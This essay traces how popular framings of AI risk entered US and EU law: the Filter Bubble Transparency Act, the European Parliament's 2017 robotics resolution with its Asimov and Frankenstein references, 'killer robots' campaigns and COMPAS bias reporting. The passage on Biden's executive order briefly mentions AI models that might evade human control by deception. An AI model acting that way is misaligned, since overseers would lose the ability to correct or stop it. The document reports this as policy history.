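# How popular accounts of AI risk entered the language of legislation and regulation

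## What is a popular framing of AI risk, and how can one show that it reached a law?

Popular accounts of AI risk are books, essays, news investigations, open letters and films that explain to the public how artificial intelligence could cause harm. Their subjects include hiring software that treats some groups unfairly, recommendation systems that steer what people read, and future machines that nobody can switch off. Since the later 2010s, legislators in the United States and the European Union have drafted laws on the same subjects, and phrases that writers coined or spread for a general audience now appear in hearings, resolutions, bills and statutes. Some of these phrases brought a real insight into law, others brought a misleading picture, and a few lost nearly all their content and survive only as titles.

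### Framing and metaphor

Framing an issue means describing it in a way that emphasizes some parts and leaves others out. Researchers usually start from the communication scholar Robert Entman's 1993 definition, in which a writer who frames an issue selects certain parts of it and makes them "more salient", and so promotes a particular account of the problem, its cause, its moral character and its remedy. The definition is still in use. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025), for example, included it in the instructions for a language model that sorted news coverage of mpox into frames.

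A metaphor frames a subject by comparing it to something else. Calling data "the new oil" presents it as a commodity that belongs to whoever extracts it, and leaves little room to ask how they got it. Comparing data to labour draws attention to the claims of the people who produced it. Both comparisons appear in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, in which the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI. Maas sorts them by what they describe: what AI is (a brain, a trick), how it works (an agent, a pattern-matcher), how people relate to it (a tool, a frontier), what people use it for (a judge, a weapon) and what side effects it has (a pollutant, a driver of catastrophe). Maas also lists the concerns each analogy tends to raise among policymakers, such as hype for "trick" and proliferation for "weapon". On Maas's view, no analogy is simply false, but each suits some purposes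 better than others.

Maas finds analogies at work in five stages of a technology's life:

- Inventors and investors respond to them. The phrase "computer on wheels" helped to keep engineers interested in electric cars after General Motors cancelled its EV1.
- Scholars choose what to study by them. The comparison of software code to legal text drew lawyers into the study of code.
- Campaigners use them to get a subject onto the agenda, as when they dwelt on the injuries that blinding lasers cause.
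- Officials choose their instruments by them. Those who think of AI as a "product" reach for product-safety law, which does little about risks that arise during development.
- Legislators and courts extend old rules by them. A US court that likened a chatbot to a search engine might shield its maker from liability for unlawful speech, while a court that treated it as an author of content would not.

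Experiments find that metaphors have modest effects on people's opinions. But the five stages show why a phrase can matter long before anyone writes it into a statute.

To count metaphors, researchers need rules for recognising them. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, built a set of rules from MetaNet, a database of 685 metaphors in the form "ARGUMENT is WAR". Stone split each entry at the verb, kept the half that supplies the image, and grouped similar images by hand, so that "battlefield", "attacking" and "invading a territory" all went into a single WAR frame. Some entries fitted more than one frame. Stone put "the path of a boat", as an image of a nation's future, under JOURNEY rather than MACHINE/TRANSIT because it stresses movement and direction. Stone then checked the frames against 82 published studies of political metaphor. The final set has 22 main frames and 27 variants within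 them, such as JOURNEY/RACE, for a total of 49. A coder who meets "we must outpace our rivals" files it under JOURNEY/RACE and can then ask what the image of a race implies: speed, competitors, a finishing line, and little thought about what comes after it. Stone used only English-language studies and has not yet tested whether two coders working separately would agree.

Other studies start from the issue rather than the image. In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched more than seven million news articles for four stories about AI: competition between powers, killer robots, an economic gold rush, and a world without work. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) studied speeches about AI and work in 33 parliaments. A language model, given the text of each speech but not the speaker's party, coded the diagnosis (threat or opportunity) separately from the response (regulation,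 investment, training or compensation). Coding them separately is useful because two politicians can share a fear but want opposite laws.

These methods measure how often a frame occurs. They cannot show where a speaker got it.

### Where a phrase can land

A popular source here means a book, essay, news investigation, open letter or film for a general audience, as opposed to a technical paper. When government uses a phrase from such a source, the phrase's legal force depends on where it appears.

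A speech is the weakest place for the phrase to appear. It binds nobody, though it may put the subject on the agenda. Testimony to a committee isn't binding either, but it enters an official record that drafters can consult. In a resolution, a chamber votes to state a position or to ask someone else to act. The European Parliament, for example, can use one to request a bill from the European Commission, which may decline. A recital is an introductory clause of an EU act or resolution that gives reasons and helps judges interpret the rest, but creates no duty by itself. Findings and headings in American bills serve a similar purpose.

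An executive order is a US president's written direction to federal agencies. It requires officials to act until a later president revokes it. A definition clause sets the meaning of a term. It creates no duty on its own, but it determines who the law's commands apply to. An operative provision is a clause that creates a duty, prohibition, power or penalty.

This ranking is rough. An executive order can change more in a month than a statute does in years, and an operative provision in a bill that fails has no legal effect. What happened to the document therefore matters as well as where the phrase appears in it.

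Definition clauses deserve the closest reading because mistakes in them last. Maas points out that courts in many jurisdictions read legal terms by their ordinary meaning, so a judge may not understand "frontier AI" as specialists do. Drafters can also choose a term that later no longer serves their purpose. For example, the Outer Space Treaty barred states from placing nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Soviet Union then developed a system that could carry them through space without technically orbiting.

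### Four grades of evidence, and a rival explanation

Writers on AI policy often say that a book "inspired" a law. The evidence for such a claim comes in four grades, from strongest to weakest:

1. Naming. A sponsor, committee or drafter names the book, article or author in the record.
2. Participation. The author testified, or advised the people who wrote the text.
3. Shared wording. A distinctive phrase passes from the source into a draft, and from that draft into its successors.
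4. Timing. The source appeared, and a law on the same subject followed.

Even the strongest grade of evidence, a sponsor naming a famous author, shows only that the sponsor knew the work, since the sponsor may have drafted the bill first and looked for an endorsement afterwards. Participation shows access, but not necessarily influence. Shared wording is good evidence only when the phrase is unusual. A case that rests on timing alone should count as no more than possible, because timing is consistent with almost any explanation.

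The main alternative to direct borrowing is that the popular account and the law drew on a common source. Journalists and drafters often read the same technical papers and talk to the same experts. If a magazine writer and a committee lawyer both take the term "machine learning" from computer scientists, the bill will resemble the article although neither writer borrowed from the other. To rule this out, one needs a feature that the bill shares with the popular source but not with the technical literature, such as a coined term, a particular anecdote or a mistake.

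Three questions help judge whether a phrase served the law well, which is a separate issue from where it came from. Does the phrase refer to something real? Does it become a duty that people can follow and officials can enforce? What does it leave out? The third is close to Maas's advice to ask what any metaphor hides and with what consequences.

### The Filter Bubble case

In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the internet activist Eli Pariser argued that search engines and social networks use personal data to choose what each user sees, so that people are shown different selections of the world without noticing. In 2019, five US senators from both parties introduced the Filter Bubble Transparency Act. The law firm McGuireWoods told its clients in *Bipartisan Bill Seeks to Increase Internet Transparency and Consumer Control Over Content* that the bill took its name from the book.

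There is good evidence of naming. *Thune, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Increase Internet Platform Transparency* (2019), the press release from Senator John Thune's office announcing the bill, identifies Pariser as the author of *The Filter Bubble* and quotes his endorsement of the bill as "a big step toward making these algorithms more visible". Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote another bestseller, *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, endorsed the bill in the same release.

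There is much less evidence that Pariser helped shape the bill. Senator Thune, a South Dakota Republican, held a hearing in June 2019 and said there that it was partly meant to inform a bill then in preparation. The official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Optimizing for Engagement* (2024), lists four witnesses: Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a Google director, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, and Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute. Pariser is not among them. The endorsement proves that Pariser was in contact with the sponsors by the day they announced the bill, but it does not show who shaped the text.

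Transcription errors can also mislead a search for when a phrase entered the debate. In the remarks that Senator John Thune's office published as *Thune Presses Experts on Companies' Use of Technology* (2019), Thune refers to the "so-called 'filter bubble'". The printed transcript has "filter level" at the same point, presumably because a transcriber misheard. Anyone who searched that passage of the transcript for "filter bubble" would miss it and might conclude that the phrase came into the debate later.

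Shared wording shows a clear chain of borrowing, but the chain begins with a senator. At the June hearing Thune complained of "opaque algorithms" and wanted people to use platforms "without being manipulated by algorithms powered by their own personal data". The long title of the U.S. Congress' *Filter Bubble Transparency Act*, as House members drafted it in 2021, describes users engaging "without being manipulated by algorithms driven by user-specific data". Hendrix (2021), in *Document*, described the House text as nearly identical to the Senate's. The drafters therefore copied from Thune and from one another. The only wording they can be shown to have taken from Pariser is "filter bubble". Timing adds little evidence of his influence, since eight years is a long gap and Thune's examples at the hearing were more recent. He cited a Bloomberg report from that April on how YouTube chased engagement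 and a *New York Times* report from that June on what YouTube recommended to viewers of sexual content.

The bill and the popular account can't both have taken the phrase "filter bubble" from an earlier source, because Pariser coined it. A shared source is more plausible for the underlying worry. Harris described that worry to the senators in quite different images, none of which reached the bill. One was a "voodoo doll-like version of you" on a Google server, which the company tests with one video after another to see which keeps you watching.

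AGORA's *Kids Online Safety Act, Title II (Filter Bubble Transparency)* (2024), a copy of the 2024 text in a public archive of AI legislation, uses "filter bubble" only in the heading. The rest of the text uses the term "opaque algorithm" for a system that selects or ranks what a user sees based "in whole or part" on "user-specific data that was not expressly provided ..." for that purpose. The opposite is an "input-transparent algorithm", which may use only what the user supplied on purpose: search terms, saved preferences and the accounts the user follows. It may not use browsing history or inferences about the user. Approximate current location counts as supplied even if the user did not type it in. A system that uses only a person's age, to block unsuitable material, is exempt from the "opaque" label.

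A platform with an opaque algorithm would have to notify users and let them switch easily to an input-transparent version at the same price. The notice could appear just once and users could dismiss it, but the terms and conditions would have to include a fuller description. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, would enforce both duties as it enforces its rules on unfair or deceptive practices.

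The bill does better than its title on the test of reality. Platforms undisputedly rank content by inferred personal data. Whether this seals people into bubbles is harder to establish, and Thune said only that "some have suggested" it may contribute to polarisation. The bill's duties apply whether or not bubbles exist. The bill also passes the test of enforceability, because an engineer can tell which data go into a ranking. When the senators introduced it, they could point to Twitter's "sparkle icon", which already let users switch between a personalised and a chronological timeline.

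The bill leaves out more than its sponsors' language suggests. It classifies an algorithm as "opaque" based on the user data it uses, not on whether anyone can understand it. A company that published all its code would still run an "opaque algorithm" if it used browsing history, while a neural network that nobody could explain would count as "input-transparent" if it used only search terms and followed accounts. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a co-sponsor, said that users could choose to see posts in the order people posted them, and Thune's office later spoke of an "algorithm-free option", but the text requires neither. A feed that ranks posts by their popularity across the whole platform would qualify. So would a feed drawn entirely from like-minded accounts that the user has chosen to follow, even though this is about as close to a filter bubble as most people get.

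Later drafts also moved away from the book's original target. The 2019 bill covered large platforms and had special rules for search engines. The 2024 version has no size threshold and covers sites that "predominantly" provide "a community forum for user-generated content", which would hardly describe a general search engine. The 2021 House definition covered the "order or manner" in which users receive information, according to lawyers writing on JD Supra, a legal news site. By 2024 drafters had tightened this to selection, order, prioritisation and prominence.

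Seven years after its introduction, the bill is still not law. The 2019 version got no further than referral to committee, according to LegiScan's *Filter Bubble Transparency Act* (2019). Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2021, the Commerce Committee approved it unanimously in 2023, and the full Senate passed it on 30 July 2024 as part of a larger children's safety bill, as Senator John Thune's office reported in *Thune Applauds Senate Passage of His Big Tech Transparency Bill* (2024). The House did not act on it before that Congress ended. Senators tried again in May 2025 with the *Kids Online Safety Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), and on 5 August 2026 the Commerce Committee gave another unanimous approval, which sent the bill to the Senate floor, according to *Thune's Big Tech Algorithm Transparency Bill Unanimously Approved by Committee* (Senator John Thune's office, 2026). The House had meanwhile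 passed its own package by 267 votes to 117. In *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*, Stanciuc (2026) expected a clash because the House package omits the duty of care that senators consider essential. The filter bubble provisions depend on the outcome of that dispute, though it has little to do with them.

### Human-like words in definitions

Much of the vocabulary in AI statutes did not come from bestsellers. The Filter Bubble text defines a ranking system as a computational process that may derive from "algorithmic decision-making" or "machine learning". Both phrases liken a program to a person, and at least the second came from research. Computer scientists have used "machine learning" since the 1950s for programs that adjust themselves to data, so the common-ancestor explanation fits better here. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability*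 (2026), a commentary critical of such language, concedes that "agent", "memory" and "machine learning" have legitimate technical origins. It objects when lawmakers and marketers use the terms as if they described a mind.

The word "decides" shows how a popular framing of AI gets into law. The US National AI Initiative Act of 2020 defines AI as a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions" towards objectives that humans set. The phrase matches a 2019 definition by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, almost word for word, which shows that Congress took it from there. Brookings objects that "make decisions" treats a system's output and a person's choice to act on it as one event. This matters in court because, if a law covers only systems that "make" hiring decisions, an employer can have a manager approve every score and argue that the software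 merely advised. Colorado's legislators closed part of this gap in 2024 by also covering systems that are a "substantial factor" in a decision.

The definition of an AI system in the EU's AI Act, adopted in the same year, depends on whether the system "infers" from its inputs how to generate outputs. The words "learning" and "reasoning" appear instead in a recital that explains what inference involves. They can influence how a judge reads the act there, but do not set its scope on their own. In *Human like or a tool?*, Reed (2025) has begun comparing this act with the American one to see how "human-like" and "tool" metaphors affect each law's approach to liability.

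"Hallucination", the usual name for a chatbot's false statements, has entered official language less easily. Novelli, Floridi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Artificial in "Artificial Intelligence"* that the word imports an idea from psychopathology and hides the fact that many errors are foreseeable results of design choices. They prefer "deferential hazards", which seems unlikely to be widely adopted. In its 2024 guidance on generative AI, the US standards agency NIST chose "confabulation" over "hallucination" as its main term. That is also a clinical metaphor, since psychologists use the word for false memories that a patient sincerely believes. NIST's definition is more useful than the term itself, because it refers to false content that a system states confidently, which a tester can check for.

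The Brookings commentary recommends writing statutes with operational verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank", and keeping "decide" for people and institutions. This is good advice for a tool that scores loan applications, because it shows who must answer for the result. It works less well for the agents that companies now sell, which carry out long tasks and choose many intermediate steps without a person's approval. A statute that described these agents only as systems that "rank" and "classify" would leave out their autonomy, which is the property that most needs a rule.

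## What happened when lawmakers borrowed from science fiction?

Science fiction is a harder case because the writer invents the machine along with the words for it, whereas Eli Pariser named something that online platforms were already doing. The best-documented example is a resolution on the civil law of robots that the European Parliament adopted on 16 February 2017. It opens with a reference to Frankenstein's monster and has Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics in a footnote. The Parliament published the draft, the amendments, the committee's report and the debate, so readers can see which borrowed ideas its members cut, and often who wanted them removed.

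The work began in January 2015, when the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on robotics and AI. According to *Regulating Robotics*, the group's analysis and a study from the Parliament's science advisers both preceded the motion. Fiction was therefore not the only source. Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg socialist, was the rapporteur, the member who writes a draft and steers it through Parliament. Her draft, the European Parliament's *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), is dated 31 May 2016. The resolution could only ask the European Commission for a directive on liability, but the Commission would have to give reasons if it declined, according to a European Parliament press release (2017).

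### Four creatures, none of them a machine

Recital A, the opening clause, cites Mary Shelley's Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and the robot of the Czech playwright Karel Čapek as examples of how people have long "fantasised about the possibility of building intelligent machines". This is strong evidence of borrowing, because the drafters name their sources. But the examples are poor illustrations of intelligent machines. Frankenstein assembled his creature from dead tissue, Pygmalion's statue became a living woman, the Golem was clay, and the robots in Čapek's play *R.U.R.* are artificial flesh and blood. Paragraph 1 of the adopted resolution lists "absence of life in the biological sense" among the characteristics of a smart robot, which seems to exclude Čapek's robots.

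Eleftherios Synadinos, a Greek member, and the liberals Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg filed separate amendments to delete the recital. Both are among the 132 proposed changes in the European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016). Angel Dzhambazki, a Bulgarian conservative, wanted to add that people had feared such machines as well as fantasised about them. The committee accepted none of these changes. The adopted text, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), keeps recital A exactly as Delvaux drafted it.

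The quarrel continued in the chamber on 15 February, according to the multilingual record of the debate (European Parliament, *A robotikára vonatkozó polgári jogi szabályok*, 2017). Kallas, later Estonia's prime minister, thought books and films were good for starting emotional discussions but a bad basis for decisions. She told members that anyone who pictured robots as they appear in *Star Wars* or *The Terminator* would misunderstand them. Dita Charanzová, a Czech liberal, was honoured by the reference to her country's literature but objected to mixing science fiction with a real problem of liability. The Green member Karima Delli complained instead that Hollywood had spent thirty years showing the public the promise and danger of these machines, while politicians were only now starting to address the law.

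The recital created no duty and probably did little harm by itself, but its picture of the intelligent machine as a thing with a body may have mattered more. The resolution's criteria for a smart robot include "at least a minor physical support", which excludes programs that rank job applicants or refuse loans, although other paragraphs refer to AI in general. This criterion may not have come from fiction, since a committee thinking about driverless cars, drones and surgical robots might well have arrived at it too.

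### The survival of the species

In draft recital I, the boldest sentence in the document, Delvaux warned that AI might surpass human intellect in a way that, unless people prepared for it, could challenge "humanity's capacity to control its own creation" and perhaps its capacity to ensure "the survival of the species". Five amendments dealt with that sentence.

| Version | When AI might surpass human intellect | Danger to control and survival |
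|---|---|---|
| Draft recital I | "within the space of a few decades" | Stated |
| Amendment 60 (Schaake, Kallas, van Miltenburg) | Whole recital deleted | Deleted |
| Amendment 61 (Axel Voss) | A few decades | Deleted |
| Amendment 62 (Dzhambazki) | A few decades | Kept, but "at some future point" and only without close monitoring |
| Amendment 63 (Notis Marias) | A few decades, and only "to some degree" | Kept |
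| Amendment 64 (Delvaux) | "in a long-term perspective" | Kept |
| Adopted recital P | "in the long-term" | Gone |

The adopted wording combines Delvaux's longer time horizon with the cut proposed by Voss, a German Christian Democrat. Delvaux had been willing to keep the warning. The committee made the change, since the short version already appears in the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), which the committee sent to the full house on 27 January 2017.

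The remaining text of recital P states that AI may one day outthink people, but not why a legislator should care. Yet after dropping the danger, the committee added a paragraph that calls it essential "to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". This made political sense, because people who disagree about extinction can still vote for human control. But the paragraph is weak policy because it doesn't explain which machines might escape control or how, and nobody could test compliance with "at all times". Drafters in later years had to supply the missing definitions.

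Delvaux's draft cites no source for the warning. The physicist Stephen Hawking had told the BBC in 2014 that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and Marias, a Greek member, proposed a recital that named Hawking (as "Steven") among the scholars who had raised objections. Such warnings had certainly reached the committee, but Marias wrote his proposal after the draft came out, and the adopted text doesn't mention Hawking. Hawking's influence on Delvaux's sentence is possible but unproven.

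The committee cut some of the draft's optimistic language as well as some of its alarming language. The draft had described "potential for virtually unbounded prosperity" in the longer term, and Delvaux was among those who asked to delete the phrase.

### Asimov's Laws without the self-aware robot

Asimov, the American science fiction writer, set out three laws in the story "Runaround". A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey people unless that breaks the first law, and it must protect itself unless that breaks either of the first two. Asimov later added a "zeroth" law, which protects humanity as a whole. A footnote to draft recital L listed all four laws. According to the recital, the Laws were directed at designers, producers and operators because they cannot be converted into machine code, but only "until such time, if ever, that robots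 become or are made self-aware". This implied that a self-aware robot might have to obey the Laws itself.

In a comment that July, the Oxford Martin School (2016) called the paragraph "eyebrow-raising". Synadinos proposed deleting it. Therese Comodini Cachia and Michał Boni, two centre-right members, wanted to drop self-awareness and apply Asimov's Laws to the processes that give robots autonomy and the ability to learn. The adopted recital T draws partly on their version. It leaves out self-aware robots and directs the Laws at the people behind all robots, "including robots assigned with built-in autonomy and self-learning". This was an improvement. An engineer can find out whether a product keeps learning after its sale, but there is no agreed test for self-awareness, so nobody could have established when the draft's exception began.

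As with recital A, the borrowing is beyond dispute. The draft called the story "Runabout", and the adopted version corrects the title but still gives the year as 1943 instead of 1942. It is odd that the drafters borrowed the Laws, because Asimov used them mainly to create plots in which they go wrong. In "Runaround", a robot on Mercury is caught between a casually worded order and an unusually strong drive to protect itself. It circles a pool of selenium while the men who need the selenium run out of time. A legislator who took the story seriously would conclude that short general rules fail in situations their author did not foresee, but the recital keeps the rules and leaves out that lesson. The recital's stated reason is also dated, since developers now give language models rules of conduct in plain English, although the models do not always follow them.

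The Laws had little effect on the rest of the resolution. The annexed code of conduct for robotics engineers is based on the standard principles of medical ethics (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice), and it treats "humans, not robots, as the responsible agents". In debate, Arne Gericke, a German conservative, compared the report to a pulp novel and complained that it copied rules from science fiction, which was a fair criticism of a footnote but not of the code.

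### Kill switches, flight recorders and electronic persons

The annex includes a model "licence" for designers, under which they should build in "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" as far as reasonable design objectives allow. Engineering is the more likely source of this idea, both in the annex and in films, since factories had emergency stop buttons long before anyone worried about rebellious robots. The qualification about reasonable design is sensible, because a surgical robot that stops suddenly in mid-operation may do more harm than one that finishes the stitch.

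Paragraph 12 of the resolution, which was not in the draft, calls for advanced robots to carry a "black box" that records every transaction, "including the logic that contributed to its decisions". The term has its aviation meaning here, which is confusing today because in debates about algorithms a black box usually means a system whose reasons nobody can see, the problem this recorder was meant to remedy. The demand was ambitious. A recorder can log a neural network's inputs and outputs, but the "logic" between them is spread over millions or billions of numerical weights, and a copy of those weights does not explain a decision.

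The idea of "electronic persons" drew the most attention. Delvaux's draft asked the Commission to explore a legal status for the most sophisticated robots, "with specific rights and obligations", including a duty to make good any damage. A compensation fund would accompany the status and could also receive investments, donations or payments for the robot's services. Paragraph 59(f) of the text the Parliament adopted placed the status "in the long run", left out the rights and mentioned only the duty to pay for damage. The adopted description of the fund no longer included investments, donations or payments for services.

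A less noticed change went further. The draft said that the more a robot could learn or act on its own, "the lower other parties' responsibility should be". The adopted paragraph 56 reverses this, so that greater autonomy and longer training increase the responsibility of whoever trained the robot. It adds that "at least at the present stage" a human, and not a robot, must be responsible. These changes left little need for the legal category of electronic person.

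There was a serious argument for making robots legal persons. The law already treats companies as persons so that they can own assets and pay debts. If a learning robot did damage that neither its maker nor its owner could have foreseen, the victim could sue a registered robot that had its own fund. Evelyn Regner, an Austrian socialist, made the comparison with companies in the debate. Gilles Lebreton, of the French far right, raised the practical objection that makers and users could escape responsibility by hiding behind the robot. A fund also doesn't require the robot to be a person. The dispute depends on whether a gap in liability exists at all, and strict liability closes much of it, because a maker who must pay regardless of fault cannot plead that the robot's behaviour was unforeseeable. Delvaux's draft had proposed strict liability as the rule, but the final text left the choice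 to a later study and so weakened the best alternative to its most controversial idea, robot personhood.

Nathalie Nevejans, a lecturer in law at the University of Artois, led the opposition outside the Parliament. The Legal Affairs Committee had commissioned her study *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (2016) for this project. In March 2018 she wrote an open letter, signed by more than 150 experts, asking the Commission not to create electronic persons. The letter disputed what the RENFORCE Blog (2018) summarises as a "science fiction-based assumption" that humans could not be held liable for the acts of self-learning robots. It also argued that treating robots as natural persons would give them human rights, and that treating them as companies or trusts would presuppose humans to direct the company or act as trustee.

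The charge about science fiction holds for recital A and the Asimov footnote, where the drafters name their sources. It is much weaker for paragraph 59(f), which reads like the work of lawyers, who had been discussing legal personhood for AI for decades (Lawrence Solum published "Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences" in 1992). The literary opening may have hurt the proposal by making a technical suggestion about insurance look like a plan to give androids their freedom. Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017) regretted that most headlines about the committee's vote were about personhood and overlooked the code of ethics, which its author thought most valuable.

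Sources differ on the final vote. The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, in its Legislative Observatory, gives 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions. The press release from that day and Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* both give 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions. The majority was comfortable by either count, but Delvaux was unhappy and blamed a "coalition of the right" for refusing an open debate. As Agence Europe's headline indicates, Parliament had rejected her suggestion of a general basic income. The adopted text kept the idea of electronic persons, which members had mocked as science fiction the evening before.

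### What later EU law kept

The Commission never proposed electronic persons, and the Parliament soon dropped the idea. In October 2020 the Parliament recommended making operators of high-risk AI liable for the damage it causes, as The Nomad Today reported in *EU Parliament recommends stricter liability rules for AI operators*. The attached draft law specified that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. A revised EU directive on product liability, adopted in 2024, counts software as a product, so the maker of a defective AI system is liable much as the maker of any other defective product is. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

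Some of the more modest ideas from 2017 have counterparts in the AI Act, which members approved in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and the people overseeing them must be able to interrupt them with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Providers must register many of these systems in an EU database. People must be told when they are dealing with an AI system, much as the 2017 licence for designers asked that robots be "identifiable as robots". The act also drops the requirement of a physical body, since its definition covers systems that exist only as software.

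These similarities do not prove that the act borrowed from the resolution, because logging, emergency stops and registers are ordinary product safety tools that the drafters would have known anyway. The act does not use the words "kill switch", "black box" or "electronic person". Where it overlaps with the 2017 text, it requires less, and its requirements are ones an inspector can check. For example, it requires a record of events instead of a record of the machine's logic. Companies do not yet have to comply with the rules for high-risk systems, which the Parliament voted to postpone on 16 June 2026, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reported.

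### "Killer robots" and human control

Fiction has influenced arms control for longer. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, subtitled "The Case Against Killer Robots", and the following April a group of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. The term "killer robots" referred to weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The campaign's name evoked film imagery, but its central legal phrase came from Article 36, a British group that works on the law of weapons. In 2013 the group began to argue that states should require "meaningful human control" over individual attacks.

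The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons refers to "judgment" rather than "control". It is dated two days after the Human Rights Watch report, so it is unlikely to be a reply. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Control" suggests a person supervising a particular weapon during a particular attack, while "judgment" can be exercised earlier, when a commander decides where and when to launch a system that will then find its own targets. In a paper for UN talks in Geneva in 2018, the US government argued that an operator who approves every strike by reflex has control but exercises hardly any judgment. This is a good point against a careless reading of the campaigners' phrase. But under the "appropriate" standard, the department that wants to use the weapon decides how much judgment is required.

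The film *Slaughterbots* appeared in November 2017, the same week that a UN group of government experts first met to discuss autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, made it with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In the film, palm-sized drones with face recognition and a small explosive charge hunt down students and politicians, and Russell then tells viewers that the technology is within reach. The danger comes from cheap weapons that anyone could release in thousands, rather than from a machine with a will of its own, as in *The Terminator*. This makes the film's scenario more useful to legislators. Paul Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, objected in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that armies could defend against small drones and that governments had no reason to mass-produce them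 for killing civilians. Russell and colleagues replied there that defences were inadequate and that such weapons would spread.

Campaigners showed the film to diplomats in Geneva, but its effect on any government's position is unproven. It can't have supplied the phrase "meaningful human control", which was four years older. In September 2018 the European Parliament passed a resolution that defined lethal autonomous weapons as those "without meaningful human control" over selecting and attacking individual targets. A later report, described in the European Parliament's *Guidelines for military and non-military use of Artificial Intelligence*, called for an EU strategy to prohibit them. Neither text binds any army, and the AI Act excludes military systems.

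The Geneva talks, held under a treaty on conventional weapons, work by consensus and so favour words that every military power can accept. In 2019 the states endorsed eleven guiding principles that refer to "human responsibility" and "human-machine interaction". One of them warns against anthropomorphising the technology, which could almost be read as a criticism of the campaign's name. A 2025 draft refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining the Pentagon's word, "judgement", with the campaigners' word, "control". The compromise may keep both sides negotiating, but it doesn't settle who must do what before a weapon fires.

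Meanwhile, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 in December 2024 for further consultations. Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a binding treaty by 2026, but that year began without one. The states were still divided over whether their draft should become binding law, and were due to report to the existing treaty's review conference in November.

### Terminators and a submarine

Leaders have sometimes referred to films explicitly. In September 2019 the British prime minister Boris Johnson asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would bring helpful robots for an ageing population or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". He went on to call for shared principles on new technology, a request that did not depend on the terminator image. The line drew attention to the speech, but no one has shown that it changed any policy.

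When President Biden signed his executive order on AI in October 2023, the Associated Press reported that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine, at Camp David. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who watched it with him, volunteered that if Biden had not already been concerned, "he saw plenty more to worry about". Reed's remark is good evidence that the film made an impression on Biden, but poor evidence that it shaped the order. The White House had already obtained safety promises from AI companies that July. The AP also mentioned fake images of Biden and a demonstration of voice cloning, which are much closer to the order's provisions on labelling AI-made content. Only one clause, on models that might evade human control by deception, recalls the film's villain, and AI safety researchers had been describing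 that danger for years.

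## How did "algorithmic bias" and "black box" pass from bestsellers and journalism into bills and rules?

The books and articles that made "algorithmic bias" and "black box" familiar described software that employers, lenders and courts already used. Lawmakers who borrowed from them did not have to guess what the machines would be like, as the European Parliament had to do with robots. But the popular accounts gave them little help in deciding which differences between groups count as bias or how much a company must reveal about its software.

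### Two bestsellers, an investigation and a film

In *The Black Box Society* (2015), the law professor Frank Pasquale wrote about the hidden methods of search engines, credit bureaus and finance firms. The title refers to both the aircraft recorder and a system whose reasons nobody can see. Pasquale argued that companies record nearly everything people do and hide the conclusions they draw from it. The book mostly blames this secrecy on law and business practice, including locked files, trade secrets and deliberate complication, so the natural remedy is disclosure, at least to regulators.

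Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who had worked for a hedge fund, published *Weapons of Math Destruction* in 2016. The title refers to models that are opaque, operate on a large scale and do damage. In one of O'Neil's cases, Washington, D.C., fired a well-regarded schoolteacher because of a score that nobody could explain to her. O'Neil also described feedback loops, in which a model helps cause the outcome it predicts. When an employer screens applicants by credit record, people with debts stay out of work and their records get worse, which makes the model seem to have been right about them.

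The same year, ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, a news investigation of COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. It opened with two people from Florida. Brisha Borden, a Black teenager who had picked up a child's bicycle, got a high score, and Vernon Prater, a white man with a record of armed robbery, got a low one. Two years later Borden had no new charges and Prater was serving eight years for a warehouse burglary.

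The film *Coded Bias* (2020), directed by Shalini Kantayya, follows the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini and also features O'Neil. It drew on *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how accurately three companies' programs identified the sex of 1,270 members of parliament from six countries in photographs. The worst program was wrong about 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none was wrong about more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

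### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and scores of 1 to 4 count as low. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters used a public records request to get the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and counted how many were booked for a new offence within two years.

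Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of Black people had a medium or high score, against 23% of white people. Among those with a new arrest, 48% of white people had a low score, against 28% of Black people. Even after adjusting for prior crimes, age, sex and later arrests, the reporters found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score.

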